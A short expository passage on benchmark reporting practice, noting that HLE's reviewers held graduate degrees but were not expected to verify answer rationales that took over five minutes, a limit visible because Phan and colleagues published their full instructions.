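Reporting only reviewers' qualifications can mislead readers. All of HLE's reviewers had graduate degrees, but they were not expected to fully verify an answer's rationale if doing so would take more than five minutes. Readers can learn this because Phan and colleagues published the full instructions.
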